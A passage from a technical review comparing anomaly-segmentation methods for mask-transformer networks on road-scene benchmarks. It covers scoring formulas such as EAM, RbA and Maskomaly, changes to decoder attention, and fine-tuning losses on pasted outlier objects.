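The exponential curves upwards, so splitting the support reduces the sum and the border looks more anomalous than the interior. A straight line would score both the same. The tanh curves downwards, so RbA gives the border a lower anomaly score than the middle of the road. This happens because RbA adds up the class scores, which assumes that the classes exclude each other. With the product for independent classifiers, the rejection probability in the example would be 0.25 for the road pixel and 0.29 for the border pixel, so the border would again look slightly more anomalous.

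EAM and RbA solve the problem only if the two mask values at the border add up to about one. If both masks drop to 0.2, the support for the known classes is only 0.4, and the pixel still looks fairly anomalous. Maskomaly's rule covers this case too, because both values exceed 0.1, but it is much cruder and can also lower the scores of real unknown objects. An unknown object on which a road mask and a car mask both reach 0.15 would have a rejection score of about 0.85, but the rule reduces it to 0.001. The published algorithm does not require the two masks to belong to different classes, so two faint road masks over the same object have the same effect.

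Adding up the support can also make an unknown object look known. Suppose a forklift gets a class score of 0.4 for "car" and 0.4 for "truck" from two different masks. AEM gives it −0.40, which is more anomalous than an ordinary border. EAM gives it about −0.80, and RbA gives it −0.76, almost the same as the middle of the road. All three border remedies treat split support as a sign that the pixel is known, but for an unfamiliar vehicle it may be the only sign that the object is unknown.

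EAM and RbA give different results if a single mask covers the forklift and its query's probability is split between known classes. With a mask value of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.45 for "car", 0.45 for "truck" and 0.10 for void, EAM is −0.41 and RbA is −0.77. Only EAM counts uncertainty between known classes as evidence of an anomaly.

Nayal and colleagues ignored this kind of doubt because they found it in ambiguous background regions. They grouped pixels by their vectors of class scores with k-means, a standard clustering method, and found four patterns. Pixels of unknown objects had very low scores for every class, ordinary known pixels had one high score, border pixels had two moderate scores, and ambiguous background pixels had several weak scores. Four classes with a score of 0.2 each give an AEM of −0.20, which looks anomalous, but an RbA of −0.79. In street scenes with much cluttered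 background, the false alarms that RbA avoids this way should outnumber the extra objects it misses, though the clusters do not show how often an unknown vehicle produces the same pattern.

### Comparisons on the same network

The fairest way to compare formulas is to apply them to the same trained network. The table collects such comparisons without outlier supervision. Scores within a group come from the same kind of network, while differences between groups also reflect the backbone and training. Lost and Found refers to the Fishyscapes validation set.

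| Source and network | Score | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grcić and colleagues, Swin-L | AM | 30.9 | – | – | – |
| | AHM | 3.5 | – | – | – |
| | AEM | 51.2 | 28.0 | 66.9 | 15.3 |
| | EAM | 52.0 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 13.4 |
| Nayal and colleagues, Swin-B, one decoder layer | Max logit (same as AEM) | 58.5 | 22.1 | 77.3 | 16.9 |
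| | RbA | 61.0 | 10.6 | 78.5 | 11.8 |
| Ackermann and Sakaridis, Swin-L | Rejection only | – | – | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| | Rejection with border rule | – | – | 45.5 | 15.7 |

Combining mask values with class probabilities matters a great deal. On Lost and Found, the AP of AEM is 20 points higher than that of AM and nearly 48 points higher than that of AHM. On Fishyscapes Static, AHM does better than AM (44.4 against 30.2), but AEM reaches 86.2. AHM's very low AP on Lost and Found is probably due to surplus void masks that narrowly beat the correct mask. The obstacles are small, so even a few patches of road where this happens would contain more pixels than the true anomalies.

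Ackermann and Sakaridis report a similar result for a baseline that also relies on the strongest mask. The anomaly score is that mask's value if it belongs to a void query, and one minus the value otherwise. This baseline reached an AP of 18.6 on Road Anomaly, compared with 45.3 for their rejection score. In the example above, it would give the unclaimed object a score of 0.10 and the border between road and car 0.50. A faint void mask produces a low anomaly score, even though no known class claims the pixel.

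The remedies for borders have a much smaller effect on AP. EAM, RbA and Maskomaly's border rule change it by between −0.2 and +2.4 points, while FPR95 falls in all five comparisons, by between 1.9 and 11.5 points. This fits the border argument, because border pixels rank below the pixels with almost no support for any class and so lower AP only slightly. They become false alarms at the threshold used for FPR95, which is low enough to include partly claimed unknown pixels. Thin borders alone may not explain the largest improvements, since a drop of 11.5 points corresponds to 11.5% of all known pixels. Ambiguous background probably accounts for part of these improvements.

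Most of RbA's advantage over max logit in AP on Road Anomaly comes from fine-tuning with pasted outliers rather than from the RbA formula. In the table where Nayal and colleagues compare several methods on Mask2Former, RbA has an AP of 85.4 and max logit has 77.3, but they fine-tuned the network for RbA and not for max logit. Without outlier supervision, RbA scores 78.5, so the formula accounts for about 1 of the 8.1 points. It accounts for about half of the reduction in FPR95 from 16.9 to 6.9 on the same images, and for nearly three quarters of the FPR95 reduction on Lost and Found.

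Grcić and colleagues found a clearer advantage for EAM over AEM in panoptic segmentation, which labels pixels and separates individual objects. They relabelled 20% of the object classes in COCO, including banana, bicycle and bear, as void in the training images. They then tested how well a Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone detected these objects as unknown. Recognition quality, which falls when the network misses objects or adds false ones, was 15.3 with AEM and 18.0 with EAM. The outlines of the objects it found were about equally accurate, scoring 73.3 with AEM and 73.4 with EAM. This task is easier than finding objects that never appeared in training, because the loss had already penalised masks that spread onto the relabelled classes.

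These papers do not compare EAM with RbA on one network. *Prior2Former* (2025) implemented both for such a comparison, without outlier data, along with a standardised version of max logit. The standardised version takes a pixel's highest class score, subtracts the mean highest score of the training pixels assigned to the same class, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. This reduces false alarms on rare classes such as train, whose scores may be low even on real trains. But for Mask2Anomaly, *Prior2Former* uses a network with a modified attention mechanism, so any gap between Mask2Anomaly and the other methods reflects both the formula and the network.

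Small changes to the calculation can matter more than the choice between the main formulas. When Grcić and colleagues replaced the maximum with the energy, AEM's AP on Lost and Found barely changed (51.1 against 51.2), but EAM's fell from 52.0 to 48.5 there and from 87.3 to 69.3 on Fishyscapes Static. They nevertheless judged the two options comparable. If they computed the energy from the class probabilities, the formula probably explains the drop. With 19 known classes, log Σ_k exp(p_i(k)) is about 3.03 for a query that gives all its probability to one known class and 2.94 for one that gives it all to void, so the score would mostly reflect how many masks cover a pixel, whatever their class.

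Rai and colleagues tested several ways to combine class outputs and masks on their own trained network. The usual combination, a softmax for the classes and a sigmoid for the masks, gave an average AP of 85.6 over five datasets. Using a softmax for both lowered the average to 21.1. The comparison is biased towards the usual combination because they had fine-tuned the network on a loss that contains it.

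Another variant applies an additional softmax to the class scores L before taking the maximum, which is closer to the original maximum softmax probability. AP fell only slightly, from 85.6 to 84.2, but the average FPR95 rose from 5.5 to 10.8. Most of that rise came from Lost and Found, where FPR95 went from 9.5 to 32.7 even though AP improved from 69.4 to 70.8. The additional softmax makes borders look more anomalous. With 19 classes, its highest probability is 0.131 for a pixel that fully belongs to one class, 0.081 for a border pixel split evenly between two, and 0.053 for a pixel with no support. The border pixel's score is therefore nearly two thirds of the way from the known pixel's score to the unknown pixel's, compared with halfway for AEM.

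The choice of network affects results more than the choice among AEM, EAM and RbA. On Road Anomaly, the formula −max_k L_k reached an AP of 66.9 with the network of Grcić and colleagues and 77.3 with that of Nayal and colleagues. The gap is even wider on Lost and Found. Rai and colleagues applied the same formula to a plain Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone and got an AP of 10.6 and an FPR95 of 89.4, compared with 51.2 and 28.0 for Grcić and colleagues. *Mask2Anomaly* repeats the conclusion that the score does not work well on an unmodified Mask2Former. The results with larger backbones show that this is not true in general, but they support the point that the quality of the masks limits how well the score works.

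## Changing the network and filtering its output

The scoring formulas can only use the masks and class probabilities that the network produces. Two groups found that the standard Mask2Former decoder, which works well on known classes, is not the best for rejecting unknown objects. Rai and colleagues changed how the queries collect information from the image and added a filter that then removes part of the anomaly map. Nayal and colleagues removed eight of the nine decoder layers.

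### Masked attention

A query collects information from the image through attention. The decoder compares the query with the features at each position of a feature map, turns the comparison scores into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted average of the features to the query. Standard cross-attention averages over the whole image. Mask2Former uses masked attention, which averages only over the query's own region:

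X_new = softmax(M + QKᵀ)V + X_old.

X holds the query vectors. Q is a linear transformation of the queries, and K and V are linear transformations of the image features. M is 0 where the query's mask from the previous layer is at least 0.5, and −∞ elsewhere. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so positions outside the mask contribute nothing.

Cheng and colleagues introduced masked attention because, with ordinary cross-attention, queries need many epochs to learn to focus on one object. They expected local features to be enough for updating a query, since queries can still exchange context with each other. With a ResNet-50 backbone, masked attention raised panoptic quality on COCO from 47.1 to 51.9. Panoptic quality combines the share of objects found with the accuracy of their outlines.

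Rai and colleagues argue that masked attention harms the segmentation of unknown objects. If an object lies outside the masks of all queries, no query attends to its features. They show an example in which the network misses such an object entirely.

Masked attention limits the information that goes into a query's vector e_i, but not where the query can place its mask. The network computes the mask value sigmoid(e_i · F(x)) at every position, including those the query never attended to. A query for cars that has taken in features only from cars cannot adjust its vector to exclude a deer next to them. Even with the deer's features, the query might not make this adjustment, since it never had to exclude a deer in training.

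### Global masked attention

Rai and colleagues' replacement, global masked attention, adds a second term for the background:

X_new = softmax(M_F + QKᵀ)V + softmax(M_B + QKᵀ)V + X_old.

M_F is the foreground mask from before. M_B is its complement, with 0 where the previous mask is below 0.5 and −∞ elsewhere.

This is different from going back to cross-attention. Let A_F be the attention-weighted average of the features inside the query's mask, A_B the average outside it, and α the share of the cross-attention weight that falls inside the mask. The three mechanisms then add the following to the query:

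- Masked attention adds A_F.
- Cross-attention adds α·A_F + (1 − α)·A_B.
- Global masked attention adds A_F + A_B.

Suppose a person covers 1% of the positions, and those positions have comparison scores 3 higher than the background's. Each one then gets about 20 times the weight of a background position, but α is still only 0.17, so with cross-attention the background would make up 83% of what the query receives. Global masked attention keeps the person's features at full strength and adds the background at the same strength. An unknown object still shares the background's attention weight with everything else there, so it may contribute very little to A_B.

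Rai and colleagues compared the three mechanisms on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, using a ResNet-50 backbone. According to *Mask2Anomaly*, the network with global masked attention had none of the method's other components.

| Attention | AP | FPR95 | Cityscapes mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 20.3 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Masked | 10.6 | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| Global masked | 32.4 | 26.0 | 80.5 |

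Masked attention improved accuracy on the known classes by one point over cross-attention but halved the AP for unknown objects, as Rai and colleagues expected. Global masked attention was best on all three measures.

The attention formula may not explain the whole improvement. Mask2Anomaly also uses a frozen encoder with self-supervised pre-training, which leaves 23 million parameters to train. Rai and colleagues list the plain Mask2Former, with the same AP of 10.6, at 44 million trainable parameters, so the two networks apparently differ in their encoders as well. *Mask2Anomaly* reports that global masked attention raises mean IoU by 3.0 points on Cityscapes, but by only 0.6 on ADE20K and 0.75 on Vistas.

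The masked-attention network's very poor FPR95 is not typical either, as the earlier results with Swin backbones show. When Rai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 and kept masked attention, FPR95 fell from 89.4 to 45.8, although AP dropped slightly, to 9.1.

Global masked attention also brought little benefit in the COCO experiment of *Mask2Anomaly*, in which some object classes have no labels in training. Removing it after a separate step for finding unknown objects had been removed lowered panoptic quality on the unknown classes only from 9.1 to 9.0, and recognition quality from 12.8 to 11.3.

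Rai and colleagues also present attention maps as evidence, and a giraffe stands out clearly in the map for global masked attention. They made these maps of "negative attention" by averaging over all queries and "subtracting one". If this means one minus the average, the bright giraffe is a region that gets little attention from the queries. That would fit rejection, but not the explanation that queries need to attend to the unknown object.

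The additional computation is modest. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025), which builds on the Mask2Anomaly network, describes the inference speed as unchanged. Rai and colleagues report 258 billion operations per image for Mask2Anomaly, against 226 billion for Mask2Former. Cheng and colleagues measured the same 226 billion on COCO images, so the 258 and 226 billion figures may be for different image sizes.

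### The refinement mask

Many false alarms occur on buildings, trees and the edges between them. Rai and colleagues remove these with a refinement mask, which sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network finds a "stuff" class other than road. "Stuff" means regions without a fixed shape, such as sky, while "things" are countable objects, such as cars. Cityscapes has 8 thing classes and 11 stuff classes, so the mask filters ten classes. These include sky, building and vegetation, but also sidewalk, pole and traffic sign.

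The published formula does not match this description. It keeps the score only where a mask has a value of at least 0.5 and its query assigns a probability above 0.95 to road or a thing class. Applied literally, it would erase the scores of all pixels that no mask covers, which are the highest anomaly scores. AP would then collapse, but it does not, so Rai and colleagues probably implemented something closer to the verbal description.

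On the Lost and Found validation images, adding the filter to the otherwise complete method reduced FPR95 from 24.1 to 9.5 but raised AP only from 69.0 to 69.4. The removed false alarms therefore covered roughly one in seven known pixels, but most of them must already have ranked below the unknown objects. The filter adds about one billion operations to the existing 258 billion.

The filter assumes that unknown objects are countable and often on the road. Spilled gravel and a flooded lane are not countable, although either could keep its score as long as only the road mask covers it. A more common problem is probably a countable object that the network includes in a stuff mask, such as a grey boulder in the mask for a wall. The filter gives the boulder a score of zero, however unusual it looks.

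If the filter uses the thresholds in the formula, it cannot erase a clearly rejected pixel. A mask value above 0.5 and a class probability above 0.95 give a class score above 0.475, so the anomaly score was already below 0.525. But the filter can erase an object that was partly assigned to a known class and might have been detectable at a low threshold, such as one with an anomaly score of 0.4.

FPR95 allows a detector to miss 5% of unknown pixels. If the filter erases more than that, nearly every known pixel becomes a false alarm. The complete method's low FPR95 therefore implies that its stuff masks erased less than 5% of the unknown pixels in Lost and Found, where the obstacles are on the road.

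Rai and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which erases things instead of stuff and again spares the road. FPR95 rose to 39.1 and AP fell to 67.0. Erasing only known pixels could not have raised FPR95, so some unknown pixels must have been inside masks for cars, people or other things. Rai and colleagues take this to confirm that unknown objects are things, but it confirms this only for Lost and Found, whose creators chose countable obstacles.

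Later methods use the road in less drastic ways. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* fills in the outline of the road query's mask to get a polygon, then treats gaps in the mask within that polygon as possible anomalies. An object on the road leaves a gap even if a wall mask covers it, but not if the road mask does. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) turns the road region into a prompt for a mask decoder and combines it with the raw anomaly signals, so the road guides the result without a fixed rule erasing everything outside it.

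### The component ablation

Mask2Anomaly's remaining component, contrastive training, fine-tunes the network to give pasted objects low class scores. The table combines Rai and colleagues' component ablation with the result for global masked attention alone. All values are for the Lost and Found validation set.

| Global masked attention | Contrastive training | Refinement mask | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
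| No | No | No | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| Yes | No | No | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 35.1 | 87.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 57.2 | 31.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 69.0 | 24.1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 69.4 | 9.5 |

In the table, adding contrastive training to global masked attention raises AP by 36.6 points and lowers FPR95 by 1.9. Adding global masked attention to the other two components raises AP by 12.2 points and lowers FPR95 by 22.5. These results don't support Rai and colleagues' conclusion that global masked attention matters most for AP and contrastive training for FPR95.

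The refinement mask lowers FPR95 by 14.6 points with contrastive training, but raises it from 26.0 to 87.1 without it, even though AP improves slightly. Before the network learns to keep its masks off unfamiliar objects, stuff masks probably cover more than 5% of the unknown pixels, and the filter sets them all to zero, which would explain the increase. Contrastive training seems to make the filter safe, so adding such a filter to a network without outlier supervision is likely to cause the same failure.

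Small differences in the table mean little, because FPR95 rose from 9.5 to 13.5 when Rai and colleagues repeated the training with another random set of 300 outlier images. They also chose the settings of the contrastive training using these same 100 validation images, which favours the complete method.

The components also affect accuracy on the known classes. Mean IoU was 80.5 with global masked attention alone and fell to 78.9 after contrastive training, still 1.5 points above the plain Mask2Former. Most of that 1.5-point gain comes from trucks, a rare class whose IoU rose from 58.7 to 79.6, which adds 1.1 points to the average over 19 classes.

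### A decoder with one layer

Nayal and colleagues kept masked attention but used a single decoder layer. Its queries attend only to the coarsest feature map, at 1/32 of the image resolution, and only within masks that the network predicts before the decoder runs. The final masks still use the fine features at 1/4 resolution.

To test this choice, Nayal and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of decoder layers. With more layers, mean IoU on Cityscapes improved, but AP and FPR95 on Road Anomaly got worse. On the Cityscapes validation images, the mask losses fell as they added layers, while the class loss rose. They conclude that deeper decoders produce better masks but confuse the classes more, and that class information matters more for unknown objects than precise outlines. Adding queries, by contrast, raised AP on both Road Anomaly and Lost and Found.

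A higher class loss can reflect overconfidence as well as more class errors, because cross-entropy penalises both. A query that gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 has three times the loss of one that gives it 0.1, though both may predict the same wrong class. Overconfidence would fit the rising mean IoU better than an increase in class errors would. It would also hurt anomaly detection directly, because a query that is nearly always certain would confidently label an unfamiliar vehicle as a car.

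### Whether the two findings agree

Both groups found that some design choices help with known classes but make unknown objects harder to detect. Masked attention and additional decoder layers each raised mean IoU but lowered anomaly AP. Global masked attention improved both metrics, so this trade-off can be avoided.

The explanations are harder to reconcile. Rai and colleagues argue that the queries receive too little information about the background. Nayal and colleagues' queries receive even less, because they get only one round of masked attention, on a coarse map where a small obstacle may not fill a single cell. Yet their network detects small obstacles well. With a ResNet-101 backbone and no outlier supervision, it reached an AP of 30.1 and an FPR95 of 26.3 on Lost and Found. Rai and colleagues' nine-layer Mask2Former with the same backbone had 9.1 and 45.8, while global masked attention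 with the smaller ResNet-50 had 32.4 and 26.0.

The comparison is rough because Nayal and colleagues used the RbA score, which by itself lowers FPR95, and trained on larger image crops (512 × 1024 pixels rather than 380 × 760). The comparison still suggests that a query can reject an unknown object without attending to it.

Repeated masking could explain both results. In a nine-layer decoder, each mask determines what the query can take in next, so an early mistake can affect all later layers. A single layer gives such a mistake little chance to spread, and global masked attention gives the query information from outside its mask at every step. If this explanation is right, global masked attention should help much less in a one-layer decoder. Neither paper reports that experiment, and their existing experiments are hard to combine because Nayal and colleagues tested depth on the mostly large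 objects of Road Anomaly with a Swin-B backbone, while Rai and colleagues tested attention on small obstacles with a ResNet-50.

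## Training masks to stay off pasted objects

Unlike changing the decoder, outlier supervision gives the network examples of objects to reject. Nayal and colleagues, Rai and colleagues, and Grcić and colleagues all use it in a short fine-tuning stage after normal training. They paste foreign objects into training images in much the same way but penalise the network differently.

For RbA, Nayal and colleagues discard every COCO image that contains a Cityscapes class, which leaves about 40,000. They draw 300 at random and keep them for the whole run. Each Cityscapes image then has a 10% chance of receiving one object from this set. The procedure is a variant of AnomalyMix from PEBAL, an earlier per-pixel method that draws a new set of 300 images every epoch. Fine-tuning lasts 2,000 steps of 16 images, so only about 3,200 of the 32,000 training images contain a pasted object, and each of the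 300 COCO images is used about eleven times.

Rai and colleagues also use AnomalyMix with 300 COCO images. They train for 4,000 steps of 8 images, again 32,000 in total, with an outlier probability of 0.2. Grcić and colleagues cut objects along their labelled outlines from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, and fine-tune for 2,000 steps of 18 images.

### The RbA loss

Nayal and colleagues keep the standard Mask2Former loss and add a squared hinge loss on the pasted pixels:

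RbA loss = Σ_x max(0, α − RbA(x))², with α = 5.

A hinge loss normally switches off once a score passes the threshold α. Here that cannot happen, because RbA is minus a sum of tanh terms that are never negative, so it never exceeds zero. If S(x) = Σ_k tanh(L_k(x)) is the total support for the known classes, then for any positive α the loss at a pixel is simply

(α + S(x))²,

and its slope with respect to S is 2(α + S). With α = 5, the slope is 11.8 for a pixel with a support of 0.9 and 10.2 for one with a support of 0.1. The loss therefore pushes the support down with nearly constant force, and α acts mostly as a weight on the loss.

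This helps explain why the value of α hardly matters. On Road Anomaly, AP was 85.3, 85.2 and 85.6 for α = 2, 5 and 10, although the push is about four times as strong at 10 as at 2. With α at zero or slightly below, the push fades as the support approaches zero. AP was 84.0 to 84.4 at these settings, and FPR95 was about 9 instead of 7 to 8. This was still most of the improvement from fine-tuning, since the network without it had an AP of 78.5 and an FPR95 of 11.8.

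Nayal and colleagues also replaced the squared hinge with other losses:

| Loss on pasted pixels | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.5 | 11.8 | 61.0 | 10.6 |
| KL divergence from equal class probabilities | 79.9 | 11.3 | 63.6 | 8.8 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 80.7 | 10.3 | 64.9 | 6.9 |
| Absolute error | 80.9 | 15.8 | 67.2 | 20.4 |
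| Squared error | 80.7 | 15.8 | 69.1 | 22.1 |
| Squared hinge | 85.4 | 6.9 | 70.8 | 6.3 |

The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with the formulas. The paper defines the squared error as (RbA(x) − 5)². Since RbA is never above zero, this equals the squared hinge at every pixel, so the two losses should give the same results apart from random variation. Repeated runs with the hinge differ by only about 0.1 in AP, far less than the 4.7-point gap between the two rows. An implementation difference that the paper does not describe must be responsible, so the comparison is not good evidence for the hinge.

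The KL divergence loss trains the network to give a pasted pixel equal probabilities for all known classes. This target suits a per-pixel softmax, but it probably makes little use of a mask transformer's ability to give every class a low score.

The choice of parts to fine-tune had a larger effect than α. By default, Nayal and colleagues train only the small network that turns each query into its mask vector e_i and the linear layer that classifies the query. Together these contain 0.21% of the parameters.

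| Part fine-tuned | Share of parameters | Cityscapes mIoU | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.3 | 78.5 | 11.8 | 61.0 | 10.6 |
| Mask network and class layer | 0.21% | 82.2 | 85.4 | 6.9 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| Transformer decoder, including both of these | 1.93% | 80.2 | 85.1 | 10.2 | 72.6 | 5.5 |
| Pixel decoder | 4.66% | 81.6 | 75.8 | 10.5 | 69.8 | 6.8 |
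| Whole network | 100% | 80.8 | 76.0 | 9.5 | 73.9 | 6.0 |

By default, fine-tuning leaves the pixel features F(x) fixed. A mask value is sigmoid(e_i · F(x)), so fine-tuning can lower it on a sofa without lowering it on the road only if their features already differ. The improvement therefore suggests that the original network had much of the information needed to reject these objects, and that its masks did not use it.

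Compared with the model without fine-tuning, both runs that changed the pixel decoder had lower AP on Road Anomaly but higher AP on Lost and Found. The pixel features may have adapted to pasted objects on Cityscapes backgrounds, which would help on similar streets but not on the web images in Road Anomaly.

Training needs only a little outlier data. AP on Road Anomaly reached 83.2 after 1,000 steps, about two thirds of the gain seen after 2,000 steps, and was slightly lower after 3,000. Pasting objects into 20% of the images instead of 10% left AP almost unchanged (85.7 against 85.5) but lowered mIoU from 82.2 to 81.5. At 40%, mIoU fell to 81.3 and FPR95 rose from 7.2 to 9.2.

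Keeping most of the network frozen does not by itself preserve accuracy on the known classes. When Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned the same two components on the same pasted data, mIoU fell to 75.3 with the loss from PEBAL and 80.3 with the loss from DenseHybrid, another per-pixel method. Both losses also train the class scores L directly at every known pixel. Cheng and colleagues had got poor results from that kind of training with MaskFormer, which may explain the drop. The RbA loss applies only to pasted pixels, so the known pixels are trained with just the standard loss.

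Nayal and colleagues tuned these settings on the same images they used to report results, but SMIYC provides a separate check because its labels are hidden. On SMIYC, fine-tuning raised AP from 86.1 to 90.9 on the anomaly track and from 87.8 to 91.8 on the obstacle track. Component F1 rose by 4.8 and 10.5 points, respectively.

### The contrastive loss of Mask2Anomaly

Rai and colleagues penalise known pixels as well as pasted ones. They define l_N(x) = −max_k L_k(x), which should ideally be −1 on a known object and 0 on an unknown one. The published loss is

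- ½ · l_N(x)² on known pixels, and
- ½ · max(0, m − l_N(x))² on pasted pixels, with a margin m of 0.75.

The first term does not match the stated aim. It is smallest at l_N = 0, where the known pixel is assigned to no class, and largest near the intended value of −1. The second term moves l_N in the intended direction, but it never reaches zero because l_N is never positive. As written, the loss lowers the class scores everywhere.

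Both problems disappear if we replace l_N in the loss with the anomaly score s(x) = 1 − max_k L_k(x), which is l_N plus one. The terms become ½s² and ½ · max(0, 0.75 − s)², a standard contrastive loss. It pulls the scores of known pixels towards 0 and pushes those of pasted pixels up only until they reach the margin of 0.75, at which point no class score exceeds 0.25.

The supplement to the paper supports the same conclusion. It compares the contrastive loss with a binary cross-entropy that contains log(l_N), which is undefined for negative numbers. Replacing l_N with s fixes that formula too, apart from a missing minus sign. Rai and colleagues may therefore have used s in their experiments and written l_N in the paper. But the journal article, *Mask2Anomaly*, prints the contrastive loss unchanged and still gives −1 as the ideal value for known pixels. The publications don't make clear which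 form produced the results, but the training code, released as *Mask2Anomaly Unmasking Anomalies in Road Scene Segmentation*, would show this.

The results do not rule out that the loss was used as printed. The standard mask and class losses remain active during fine-tuning and would oppose the unwanted push on known pixels. The printed loss also pushes harder on pasted pixels, where its slope is 0.75 plus the largest class score, than on known pixels, where its slope is the largest class score alone. The fall in mIoU from 80.5 to 78.9 need not come from the error. Nayal and colleagues lost a similar 1.4 points when they fine-tuned their whole network with a loss that leaves known pixels alone, and Rai and colleagues train everything except the backbone.

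On the Lost and Found validation images, a margin of 0.75 worked best, with an AP of 69.4 and an FPR95 of 9.5. The other five margins tested gave APs of 62.1 to 66.2 and FPR95s of 11.6 to 14.9. Lowering the outlier probability from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced AP to 63.0, while raising it made little difference.

With binary cross-entropy, AP was 63.2 but FPR95 was 71.6. Rai and colleagues conclude that a margin separates known and unknown pixels better. Another possible explanation is that the refinement mask failed, as it did without contrastive training. If they also applied the mask to the network trained with binary cross-entropy, this could have happened even if the stuff masks covered only slightly more unknown pixels.

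### Void labels

Grcić and colleagues label the pasted pixels void, like the parts of Cityscapes that fall outside the 19 classes, and continue with the standard training without adding a loss.

Masks can learn to stay off pasted objects because each target mask labels every pixel 0 or 1. If a sofa is pasted onto the road, the target for "road" is 0 on the sofa and 1 on the asphalt, and the zeros train the mask just as the ones do. If the road query's mask has a value of 0.9 on the sofa, its cross-entropy there is −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.3. At a value of 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.1. The dice loss also increases when the mask spreads onto the sofa.

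Per-pixel cross-entropy gives no training signal on void pixels, because the loss −log p_y needs a correct class y and a void pixel has none. To learn from these pixels, a per-pixel network needs an addition such as a twentieth class or a loss term that rewards uncertainty.

Void labels constrain fewer masks than the RbA loss does. Suppose the image contains no trucks, but the truck query's mask covers the sofa. Because the query is unmatched, it gets the class loss for void but no mask loss. The RbA loss directly includes the query's support for "truck", along with any support from duplicate masks.

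The schemes may overlap in practice. Nayal and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both keep the standard loss while they fine-tune. To stop it from contradicting their additional losses, they would need to leave pasted pixels out of the target masks. If they do, they are already using void-label supervision. The ablations for RbA do not include fine-tuning with the standard loss alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the additional loss.

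The published results do not show which scheme is best either. On the Lost and Found validation images, EAM, which uses void labels, had the highest AP at 81.5, followed by RbA at 70.8 and the complete Mask2Anomaly at 69.4. On Road Anomaly, RbA reached 85.4 and EAM 69.4. The networks also differ in backbone and decoder, and Grcić and colleagues trained EAM on Mapillary Vistas, another street dataset, before adding the pasted objects.

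### Overlap with the test objects

Grcić and colleagues warn that pasted objects may overlap with the anomalies in the test set and make results look too good. For example, COCO contains cows, zebras and bears, and the SMIYC anomaly track contains many animals. A network could score well on that track by learning COCO objects as one additional class. Nayal and colleagues remove COCO images that contain known classes, but this does not exclude the kinds of object that appear in the tests.

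One way to examine the objection is to paste material that contains no foreign objects. Grcić and colleagues tried square patches cut at random from other images in the same training batch, and patches generated by a normalizing flow, a type of generative model, trained only on known content. They labelled both kinds of patch void, as they did the ADE20K objects.

| Pasted material | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
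|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 13.4 | 52.0 | 20.5 | 87.3 | 2.1 |
| Patches from training images | 69.7 | 8.8 | 77.0 | 10.1 | 95.8 | 0.7 |
| Generated patches | 68.9 | 8.4 | 80.6 | 4.5 | 91.9 | 0.9 |
| ADE20K objects | 69.4 | 7.7 | 81.5 | 4.2 | 96.0 | 0.3 |

Pasting in patches from the training images is enough to raise AP on Lost and Found from 52.0 to 77.0. A patch might show a piece of road or half a parked car, so it is a poor example of any particular unknown object. Training on such patches can only teach the network to leave out regions that do not fit their surroundings or have abrupt edges. Artificial edges cannot fully explain the improvement, because the real obstacles in Lost and Found do not have them.

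Some of the 25-point rise may come from training on Mapillary Vistas, since the network without pasted material trained only on Cityscapes. Comparing the three kinds of pasted material is more informative. ADE20K objects gave 4.5 points higher AP than the training patches on Lost and Found and 0.2 points higher on Static, but slightly worse results on Road Anomaly. The generated patches came within 0.9 points of the real objects on Lost and Found, with almost the same FPR95. Resemblance to the test objects therefore seems to explain little of the improvement on these sets.

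This answer is limited because the comparison uses small validation sets and the Lost and Found results do not carry over well to the hidden test images, where the network trained with ADE20K objects had an AP of 63.5 and an FPR95 of 39.2. Grcić and colleagues also did not submit the patch versions to SMIYC. On SMIYC's anomaly track, FPR95 fell from 93.9 to 4.1 with Mapillary Vistas and ADE20K objects. Patches might have done as well, but real objects are likely to have an unfair advantage on this track because it contains many animals.

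Rai and colleagues repeated the training with a second random set of 300 COCO images, and the results weakly suggest that the choice of objects matters more on some datasets. AP changed by only 0.2 points on Lost and Found and 0.6 on the obstacle track's validation images, but by 3.5 on the anomaly track's validation images and 4.9 on Static. The two larger changes are on the sets whose objects most resemble COCO photographs, as one would expect if overlap played a role. With only two training runs and as few as 10 images in a validation set, the pattern could be chance. None of the three groups reports a more direct test, which would remove from the outlier data every class that also occurs in the test images and measure how far the scores fall.

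## Masks that cover the unknown object itself

The scores described so far detect an unknown object by the lack of support for known classes, so they miss a boat that the car query's mask completely covers. But masks can overlap, and a second query's mask may also cover the boat. That mask would be positive evidence of an unknown object if it could be distinguished from the surplus masks that void queries produce on ordinary roads and buildings. Maskomaly uses annotated anomalies to select suitable queries after training. A later method, UNO, adds a class to the network and trains queries to cover outliers.

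### Queries that outline anomalies

Ackermann and Sakaridis had found queries that specialise in one known class, so they looked for queries that specialise in anomalies. Class probabilities are not a reliable guide to such queries, so they ran the network on the SMIYC validation images, where the anomalies have labels, and measured the IoU between each query's mask and the anomalies. They kept every query with an average IoU above 0.25. If A is the set of these queries, the acceptance score is

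accept(x) = max_{i in A} m_i(x) · p_i(∅),

and the full Maskomaly score is

λ · reject(x) + (1 − λ) · accept(x), with λ = 0.6.

Here reject(x) is the rejection score, which is high when no known-class mask covers the pixel. In the next table, which extends the earlier two-class example, A contains the void query.

| Pixel | Rejection | Acceptance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
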